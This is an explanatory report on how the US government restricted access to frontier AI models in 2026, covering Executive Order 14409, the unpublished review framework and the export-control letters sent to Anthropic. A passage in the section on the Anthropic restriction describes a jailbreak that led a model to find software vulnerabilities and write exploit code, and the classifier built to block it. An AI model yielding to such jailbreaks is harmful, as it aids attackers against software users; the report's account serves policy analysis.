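# Publishing the rules by which governments restrict access to AI models

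## How the US government came to control access to the most capable AI models

Since June 2026, the United States government has decided case by case whether some of the most capable AI models may be released to the public and who may use them first. It has done this through an export-control order, requests to individual companies, and a voluntary review process. The executive order behind the review process is public, but the criteria officials apply are not. Critics want the criteria published, and part of the dispute is over how much the government could publish without helping the attackers it worries about.

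Earlier policy favored less government control. In January 2025 President Donald Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, and federal oversight of new models has since relied largely on voluntary arrangements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of agreements under which the developers Anthropic and OpenAI let the National Institute of Standards and Technology see major new models before and after release.

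In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations a model called Mythos, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The law firm HSF Kramer relays reports that it found weaknesses in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology and science advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive then came to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos" (quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

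On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order is meant to give the government an "early look" at certain powerful models, according to a summary from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. According to HSF Kramer, this was the first use of US export controls on access to a frontier model.

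### Frontier models and staged release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The executive order uses the narrower term "covered frontier model" for a model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws exceeds a classified threshold. A frontier model can therefore fall outside the order if it doesn't exceed that threshold.

Control over an AI model depends on who has its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. In the *Wisconsin Law Review*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) examine what "open" means by dividing an AI system into components, which include weights, computing power, data, source code and system prompts. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through an app or a programming interface. ICLE, a law and economics research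 centre, says a fully closed firm keeps tight control over development, deployment and sale. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines.

A government can restrict access to a closed model through the one company that controls it, which can cut off every user within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have copied it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the government's review would leave out open models.

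Companies had their own reasons to release models in stages before any official asked them to. Under a programme named Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a select group of companies and agencies early access to Mythos so that they could fix vulnerabilities in their own systems, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. OpenAI said it released GPT-5.6 Sol in phases in June because unforeseen risks might appear once people combined the model with other tools, even though it judged that the model stayed below the company's own risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking. A small first group gives a developer time to notice such risks while it can still change the safeguards.

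### Withdrawal, delay and limits on users

An access restriction is a government act, by order or request, that withdraws a model from people who already have it, delays its release for everyone, or limits its release to certain people.

One form of restriction easily turns into another. The Commerce Department's June directive barred only foreign nationals. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by citizenship, HSF Kramer explains, so it disabled the models worldwide, and a limit on users became a withdrawal. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved, while everyone else faced a delay.

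The executive order has its own delay. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations cleared to use it before the public. General release comes later, and the order sets no limit on the gap between the two releases. News accounts often describe the 30 days loosely. Breaking Defense (2026), for instance, wrote of early access for 30 days before publication.

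A company can also delay a model by its own choice, and customers may not notice the difference between that and a government restriction. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". No official made that decision, so there are no government criteria to ask for.

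Requests are a less clear case, because the order disclaims any power to create a mandatory licence and a company that agrees to a request has, on paper, made a free choice. HSF Kramer doubts that the choice is free when the government can respond to a refusal with export controls at very short notice. Conner (2026) goes further in *The Many Open Questions* and calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Neither source shows that officials threatened a particular company with export controls if it refused. But Anthropic received the June directive even though it had given the government a preview of its model and worked with officials on the risks, and any developer considering a later request would know that.

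### Rules, standards and discretion

A complete decision rule for restricting access to a model has five parts. The trigger is the event that brings a model under review. The test contains the criteria, which are the facts that count for or against a restriction. The decision-maker applies the test. The procedure sets out the steps, deadlines and notice, and the remedy is what the decision-maker may impose and for how long.

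Tests differ in how much they leave to judgement. Suppose a public swimming pool wants to keep some children out of the deep end. "Nobody under 1.40 metres" is a precise rule, which a parent can check at home with a tape measure. "No weak swimmers" is a broad standard. The lifeguard has to judge each child, but a parent can still dispute the decision, because everyone knows it is supposed to be about swimming. "The lifeguard decides" is open discretion, and a parent has no grounds for disputing the decision because no criterion is stated.

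Now suppose the pool does have a height limit, but the staff keep the number secret. The lifeguard is applying a precise rule, but the family at the gate cannot tell this from discretion, since they can neither predict the answer nor show that the lifeguard measured wrongly. The threshold for covered frontier models may also be precise but secret. The terms "benchmarking process" and "threshold" suggest scores and a cut-off, but outsiders cannot check how exact these are or how closely officials keep to them.

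Transparency means that outsiders can see the rule and how officials apply it. Accountability means that the decision-maker has to justify a decision to someone who has the power to correct it. A judge who examines a secret file behind closed doors provides accountability with very little transparency. The executive order is close to the reverse: anyone can read it, and its final section states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. (Executive orders routinely carry that clause.)

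Some parties also see more of the rules than others. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* accepts that the benchmark may be classified to stop adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. It adds that companies in the process will presumably learn how their own models score, while the public will not. Large companies have also read the document that sets out the review process, while open-source developers largely got no preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In June, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, criticized the administration's choices about access, saying, "No law. No process. No oversight."

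### The agencies

Three agencies come up throughout.

- The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls and can tell a single company by letter that a specified export now needs a licence.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, also helps to protect the government's most sensitive networks, and its director decides which models count as covered.
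- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates federal cybersecurity policy and has answered for the government in the dispute over the review documents.

The executive order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role in the review process, through its standards institute, and does not mention the Bureau of Industry and Security. The restriction on Anthropic therefore came through a separate channel with its own legal basis, so publishing only the rules of the review process would not reveal the rules for the export-control letters.

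### Chronology, April to December 2026

Chatham House and HSF Kramer between them cover the events up to the start of July.

- April: Anthropic limited Mythos to selected companies and agencies.
- 2 June: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, with a deadline of 1 August for the benchmark and the voluntary review framework.
- 5 June: Trump issued a national security memorandum that directs agencies to get the most advanced models to their own national security staff.
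- 12 June: The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards for the public, and Anthropic then cut off all users.
- 26 June: OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, and the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on both Anthropic models.
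- 3 August: The White House would not disclose what was in the finished framework or who had seen it, reported Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.
- 4 August: Large technology companies met officials at the White House, and details of the framework reached the press.
- 1 September: The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it, as it explains in Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).
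- 9 September: More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had written to the White House to ask for the framework's release, reported Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.
- 4 October: Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).
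- 15 October: The task force adopted its charter.
- 30 October: The Office of the National Cyber Director replied to Protect Democracy that it would withhold all 30 records it had found.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from the adoption of its charter to work out how the government should handle the technology. The deadline is therefore 12 February 2027. Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. At their first meeting they asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

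Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes two further projects. Michael will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards). Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on an accord that AI chief executives signed with Trump in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". The White House said the meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Michael's system would give officials more information about the companies without showing the companies or the public more about how officials decide.

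### What outsiders can see of the decision rule

The review framework remains unpublished, with no report of its release by 5 December. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the administration's refusal on 30 October, which came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the document's title as "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", its date as 31 July and its length as seven pages.

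The government claims three exemptions from disclosure for those seven pages. Only one concerns classified information, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the framework is secret for national security reasons. The table sorts what is known about the review process by the five parts of a decision rule. Everything in its "public" column comes from the executive order.

| Part of the rule | Public | Reported only by the press | Classified or undisclosed |
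| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A developer asks whether a model under development is covered | Open models are exempt (Dahlkamp and colleagues) | Any further conditions in the framework |
| Test | It concerns "advanced cyber capabilities" | – | The benchmark and the threshold |
| Decision-maker | The NSA director decides which models are covered | The administration approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol (AsiaOne) | Which officials clear trusted partners |
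| Procedure | Government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Large companies have read the framework (Stan) | The text of the framework |
| Remedy | The order authorises no mandatory licence | About 20 approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol (AsiaOne) | What follows if a company declines, and how a limit on users ends |

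## How officials decide which models are covered and who may use them

Officials decide whether a powerful new model counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, someone has to choose the trusted partners that will get it before the public does. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 covers both decisions in fewer than 400 words and leaves most of the detail to the classified benchmark and the unpublished review framework.

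### Section 3 of the executive order

The official White House text assigns the work to three departments: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA director) and Homeland Security (through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA). They had 60 days and had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science and technology adviser and the Commerce Department's standards institute.

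Section 3(a) required them to build a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests whose scores let officials compare models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order doesn't define that term, as the Congressional Research Service told Congress in July, and it doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities" either. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in its publication WSGR Data Advisor, expects the classified process to produce a definition of the second term.

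The order then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. None of them has a veto. It isn't fully clear which determination is meant. The closest earlier words are "determine the threshold", so on a strict reading the NSA director sets the cut-off, and the order names nobody to apply it to a particular model. WSGR Data Advisor reads the sentence as having the NSA director decide whether each model qualifies, and press accounts generally agree. On both readings an intelligence agency makes the main decision, and the law firm expects the process to run as a classified intelligence function, without a public rulemaking to settle the terms.

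Under the order, officials are to share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate". An assessment is a model's result, so a developer could learn its own model's score without learning the threshold, the score at which a model becomes covered. In the order, the word "classified" appears only before "benchmarking process", but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* describes the threshold as classified too, which is the usual reading.

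Section 3(b) describes what a developer may do under the voluntary framework:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select those partners.

The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. The framework has to spell out the "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property that apply while the government has the model. Earlier drafts of the order reportedly had a 90-day window, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

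Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5(a) preserves whatever authority other laws already give agencies. The law firm notes that the disclaimer does not address export controls, and that a model with a covered designation would be a strong candidate for them. A developer that volunteers for review may be helping officials identify a model they could then restrict under a different law.

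The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary review could also leave the government with gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### Reported contents of the review framework

People who knew about the White House briefing on 4 August described the framework to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest account, which the table compares with the official text.

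| Subject | Official text of the order | Reported by Axios after the briefing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Those above a threshold for "advanced cyber capabilities" | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open models | No mention | Exempt, with a clause against reading the framework as a restriction on open models after their release |
| Time of submission | While a model is "under development" | As close to public release as possible |
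| Reviewers | The NSA director, after consulting others | Various officials rather than one office |
| Handling of the model | "Appropriate" safeguards | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |

The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", according to Axios. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports the same, citing a person familiar with the briefing. A model that is state-of-the-art in March may be ordinary by September, and the term could refer to general ability or to cyber ability alone. "National security risk" is broader than the order's concern with cyber capabilities and might include, for example, help with biological weapons. The two phrases could be conditions that a model must meet in addition to its benchmark score, or a loose description that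 officials gave companies because they couldn't reveal the score.

The exemption for open models is the best-supported of the reported points. Three people familiar with the policy described it to Dahlkamp and colleagues, and also said the policy focuses on the top products of US developers. The exemption may not last, since Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they were considering extending the policy to open-weight models.

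Developers of open models disagree about whether the exemption helps them. It spares them a regulatory hurdle while they try to catch up, but Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models they see as "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could choose to submit a model. The exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This probably makes little difference, since the review depends on developers coming forward and a Chinese company has little reason to hand an unreleased model to the NSA.

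By asking for models close to release, officials can test roughly what customers will get, with safeguards in place. But this leaves the developer less time to respond. It has already paid for the training and probably planned the launch, so an unexpected designation would harm it more than it would have a few months earlier.

The reported limit on employees' access is harder to interpret, because the published wording of the leak fits two readings. Nolan takes it to mean that a company's own staff could make only limited use of their model while the government examined it. That would be a substantial demand, since AI companies use unreleased models in their own work. But the order mentions insider risk as a condition on the government's access, so the limit could instead apply to government employees.

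All of these details come from anonymous sources, and some outlets may have spoken to the same people. The framework may also have changed since August. Some in the industry complained to Mitchell that the meeting gave little guidance on how the framework would work, while others said this was because it would change with the technology.

### Who saw the framework and who did not

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the 1 August deadline, according to Axios. On the morning of the briefing, those three companies and Meta still hadn't seen the final details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

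Accounts differ on which companies attended. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and Stan, citing Semafor, wrote that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source firms. These accounts could all be right if a few small firms attended but most received no invitation. Nvidia, one of the largest American makers of open-weight models, is an exception to Stan's claim about open-source firms.

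A White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three leading labs. The official also defended keeping the framework's text private, saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". This suggests at least part of the framework was unclassified in August.

Only companies that take part in the process will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A firm that missed the briefing would have to join the process to learn what it involves. People in the industry told Semafor that such firms might stay away because they knew too little (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). If that happens, secrecy will reduce participation, which is the scheme's only official way to get hold of a model. Officials also said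 at the briefing that they would hold a public event about the framework later in August, which would have told outsiders that the framework existed but not necessarily what was in it.

### How trusted partners are chosen

Under the order, developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select" the partners who get early access. The purpose of that access is "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", which suggests who might qualify, such as a power company or a maker of widely used software. But "secure innovation" could describe the work of almost any technology company, and the order has no rule for what happens when the government and the developer disagree about a partner.

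Before the order, developers decided who could use their models. Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar group, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was taking over these decisions. One of them said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future rollouts. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* presented the change as already in force, but it relied on the CNBC report without separately confirming it.

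The White House denied that the government approves private companies' AI releases. An official told CNBC that testing and meetings with government experts are voluntary, and that companies alone choose when to release a model and how widely.

The release of GPT-5.6 in June is the best test of the denial. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited in McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI was more guarded in its public announcement, saying that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had "shared" their participation with the government, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

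Sharing a list is different from submitting it for approval, and neither CNBC's report nor OpenAI's statement mentions a customer whom officials refused, so it is hard to tell how closely they screened the names. But the end of the preview also looks like an approval. According to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress quotes, the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch on 8 July, and the model became generally available the next day. The denial may be accurate in a formal sense, since OpenAI could have released the model without breaking any term of the executive order, but it is not a convincing description of what happened in June and July.

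That selection took place a month before officials finished the framework, so its criteria cannot have come from the framework. The framework may simply describe what officials were already doing. Semafor expected it to mirror evaluations already under way, and Forlini notes that Google, too, gave the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before the model's release in July.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that roughly 100 organisations had early access by early August under unpublished rules. De Mooy doesn't break the figure down by model. She calls the list of approved organisations the least examined part of the process and compares it to an industrial policy, because early access gives a company an advantage over competitors that have to wait. Axios said in August that it was unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners, and Conner still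 listed this as an open question in October. Bot Mutiny reports that Protect Democracy's request for records, which also covered the documents that identify the partners, has been unsuccessful so far.

### GOLD EAGLE and access to models

On 14 July, the administration launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with volunteers from industry under section 2(d) of the order, which is separate from the section on covered models.

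Capable AI models can find flaws in many programs at once, and several organisations may scan the same software and report the same flaw. The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse takes in these reports, has participants check them, ranks the flaws by urgency and coordinates the distribution of fixes. The White House (2026) said in its announcement that the clearinghouse had already begun to take in vulnerabilities and would reduce duplicate scanning. It does not order companies to fix anything, and the administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The lack of a stated plan for protecting data is serious because a list of unpatched flaws in critical systems would be very valuable to an attacker.

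The claim that GOLD EAGLE also controls access to models comes from one anonymous person, who told CNBC that the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of "greenlighting" which companies can use new models. Neither section 2(d) nor the official announcement gives it that role. GOLD EAGLE could still plausibly be connected to access, because participants need strong models to search for flaws, and the order names the security of critical infrastructure as a reason for giving trusted partners early access. The same companies could easily end up as both participants and trusted partners, and officials might treat membership of one group as a qualification for the other, although no official text makes that a rule.

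### A worked example

Suppose a company with 200 employees has trained a closed model. It is weaker than the leading models at most tasks but exceptionally good at finding flaws in the software that controls pumps and valves. The company wants to release it to a few partners on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 1 April. Nobody from the company attended the August briefing.

The company must first predict whether its model is covered. The order refers to advanced cyber capabilities, which the model plainly has in one specialised area. The company can run its own tests, but it has no official score to compare the results with. (The EU's AI Act, by contrast, relies on a published figure for the computing power used in training, which a developer can calculate beforehand.) The reported definition doesn't help much. The model is closed and may pose a national security risk, but it is unclear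 whether leading in only one field makes it state-of-the-art. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. The company might cautiously guess that its model is not covered, but it would have little confidence in that guess. The public text gives it no other way to settle the question except to ask.

The order sets no deadline for answering a company's inquiry, as WSGR Data Advisor notes, and the answer may come without reasons. The law firm adds that a developer has limited ability to challenge the result because the record is classified and the standard is undefined.

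If the model is covered, the order allows the government up to 30 days of access before the planned release to partners, so access could begin on 30 January at the earliest and last until 1 March. But the NSA presumably needs to test the model to tell whether it exceeds the threshold, and the order does not state whether those tests count towards the 30 days. The order sets no maximum for any other part of the schedule, including the period between the release to partners and the public release. That period was 13 days for GPT-5.6. The company's plan allows 31, which might be plenty, but one case is a poor basis for setting a launch date.

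Suppose the officials haven't finished by 1 March. Section 3 has no rule that allows an extension or counts silence as approval. Because section 3(c) disclaims any preclearance requirement, the company could release the model without violating the order, just as it could have without ever asking for a review. Its lawyers would still want to know what officials might do next under export-control law, but that isn't in the public text. De Mooy proposes that the model be released when the time expires unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its basis.

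A small water utility that wants early access to a covered model to check its pumps has two possible routes under the order. It could become a trusted partner, since protecting critical infrastructure is one of the stated purposes, or it could go through CISA. Section 2(c) directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The order sets out no eligibility rules or application procedure for either route. WSGR Data Advisor warns that a trusted partner may also have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration with the government. A successful applicant could therefore face conditions it couldn't have read beforehand.

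A contractor that maintains the utility's software would have a weaker claim to access, although it might be the one that has to fix the flaws. It does not operate the infrastructure, so it may not be able to apply through CISA and would have to argue that it serves the broader aim of "secure innovation". It would probably ask the developer to propose its name to the government, but the developer couldn't tell it what officials would look for.

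## How a restriction is imposed, by export-control letter or by request

In June 2026, officials restricted models by sending an export-control letter to Anthropic and making a request to OpenAI. Executive Order 14409 doesn't create either instrument, and it gives officials no power to stop a developer from releasing a model without asking them.

### The is-informed letter

US export controls mostly work through published lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security assigns goods, software and technology to numbered categories under its Export Administration Regulations, and a company can look up whether its product needs a licence for a particular country. With an is-informed letter, the bureau bypasses the list and tells one company, in confidence, that a specified export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the notice and public comment that usually precede a new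 rule, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. (The export statute also exempts most such actions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them.)

The US Commerce Department has sent export-control letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters usually concern particular buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and broader public restrictions often follow.

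The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that a letter doesn't need their formal sign-off and that the one to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal grounds in that letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation, section 744.22(b), that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm knows of no precedent for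 using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

### Why access inside the United States can count as an export

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a company in Seattle shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as sending the designs to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents aren't foreign persons, so the rule doesn't cover releases to them.

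It is much less clear that someone who uses an AI model receives any technology. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would mostly affect the company's own foreign staff.
- **Particular outputs.** The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify.
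- **Any access at all.** This is the broadest reading and the one that Anthropic's description of the letter supports.

Access is also the hardest of the three to defend. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the source code. The bureau said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

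Commerce's best reply may be that enough access to a model could leak the technology itself through distillation, in which a competitor sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the regulations exclude ordinary software's object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein is more generous and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

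### The restriction on Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The company says the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable.

Officials had reportedly threatened Anthropic with export controls about two weeks before the letter. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), they did so after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecommunications company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without being threatened.

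Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, triggered the June letter. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a set of prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

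On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. On that timeline, the deadline had passed almost three hours before Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., though some later accounts describe the 90 minutes as the time allowed to comply with the letter. The letter took effect immediately, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

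Lutnick wrote that Anthropic "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before it exported the models anywhere or gave any foreign person access, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He explained how to apply and set no end date. He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

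Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic couldn't tell American users from others, so it shut the models down worldwide. The shutdown may have been intended, even though it looks like a side effect of complying. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026)). If that account is right, Lutnick used a rule about foreigners to take a product away from Americans too, which export law gives him no obvious way to do directly.

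### The dispute over the evidence

The legal ground and the reported trigger don't match well. Lutnick's stated concern was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get the models, but he gave no facts to support it. The jailbreak was a weakness in Fable's safeguards that an American criminal could exploit as easily as a foreign spy. A foreign intelligence service might use a jailbreak to get past the safeguards, but Lutnick didn't make that argument in the letter.

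Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The company later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

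Anthropic had an interest in these results, but outsiders also supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. Her opinion is probably the most useful, although Anthropic had given her the report. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives also asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

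The government's supporters described a much more serious problem. David Sacks called it a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. A source close to the company denies that it refused. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments. When members asked whether his bureau had analysed the models, he referred them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce's standards institute that tests AI models.

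Anthropic and the administration disagree partly over what to compare. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had unlocked with what other models could do, and found no difference. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, even a small flaw in Fable's safeguards matters because the underlying model is so capable. Anthropic answers that thousands of hours of testing before release produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Both positions are reasonable, but a developer would need to know which comparison officials use before it could judge whether its own model was at risk of restriction.

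### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. They argued that the problem was already solved, according to the US official who spoke to Axios, but CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate and demanded more.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. His letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed under the original restriction. Bringing back the model with fewer safeguards first makes sense only if officials were relying on the selection of users to keep it safe.

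Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's paraphrase, but if CAISI did think that about the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the models had to go offline.

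Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that Lutnick defined no criteria for reimposing them and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm had a stake in the matter because it had represented Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued over the June directive. Legion dropped the case once the controls were lifted, so the court never ruled on whether they were legal.

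Commerce didn't publish an explanation when it imposed the controls. Much of what outsiders know comes from letters that reporters obtained and from officials who spoke anonymously.

| Reason given | Who gave it | How it became known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **For imposing:** risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Lutnick, 12 June letter | Reporters obtained the letter |
| **For imposing:** a serious jailbreak that Anthropic would not fix | Sacks | Public comments |
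| **For imposing:** government systems needed hardening first | An unnamed official | Press interview (Mitchell) |
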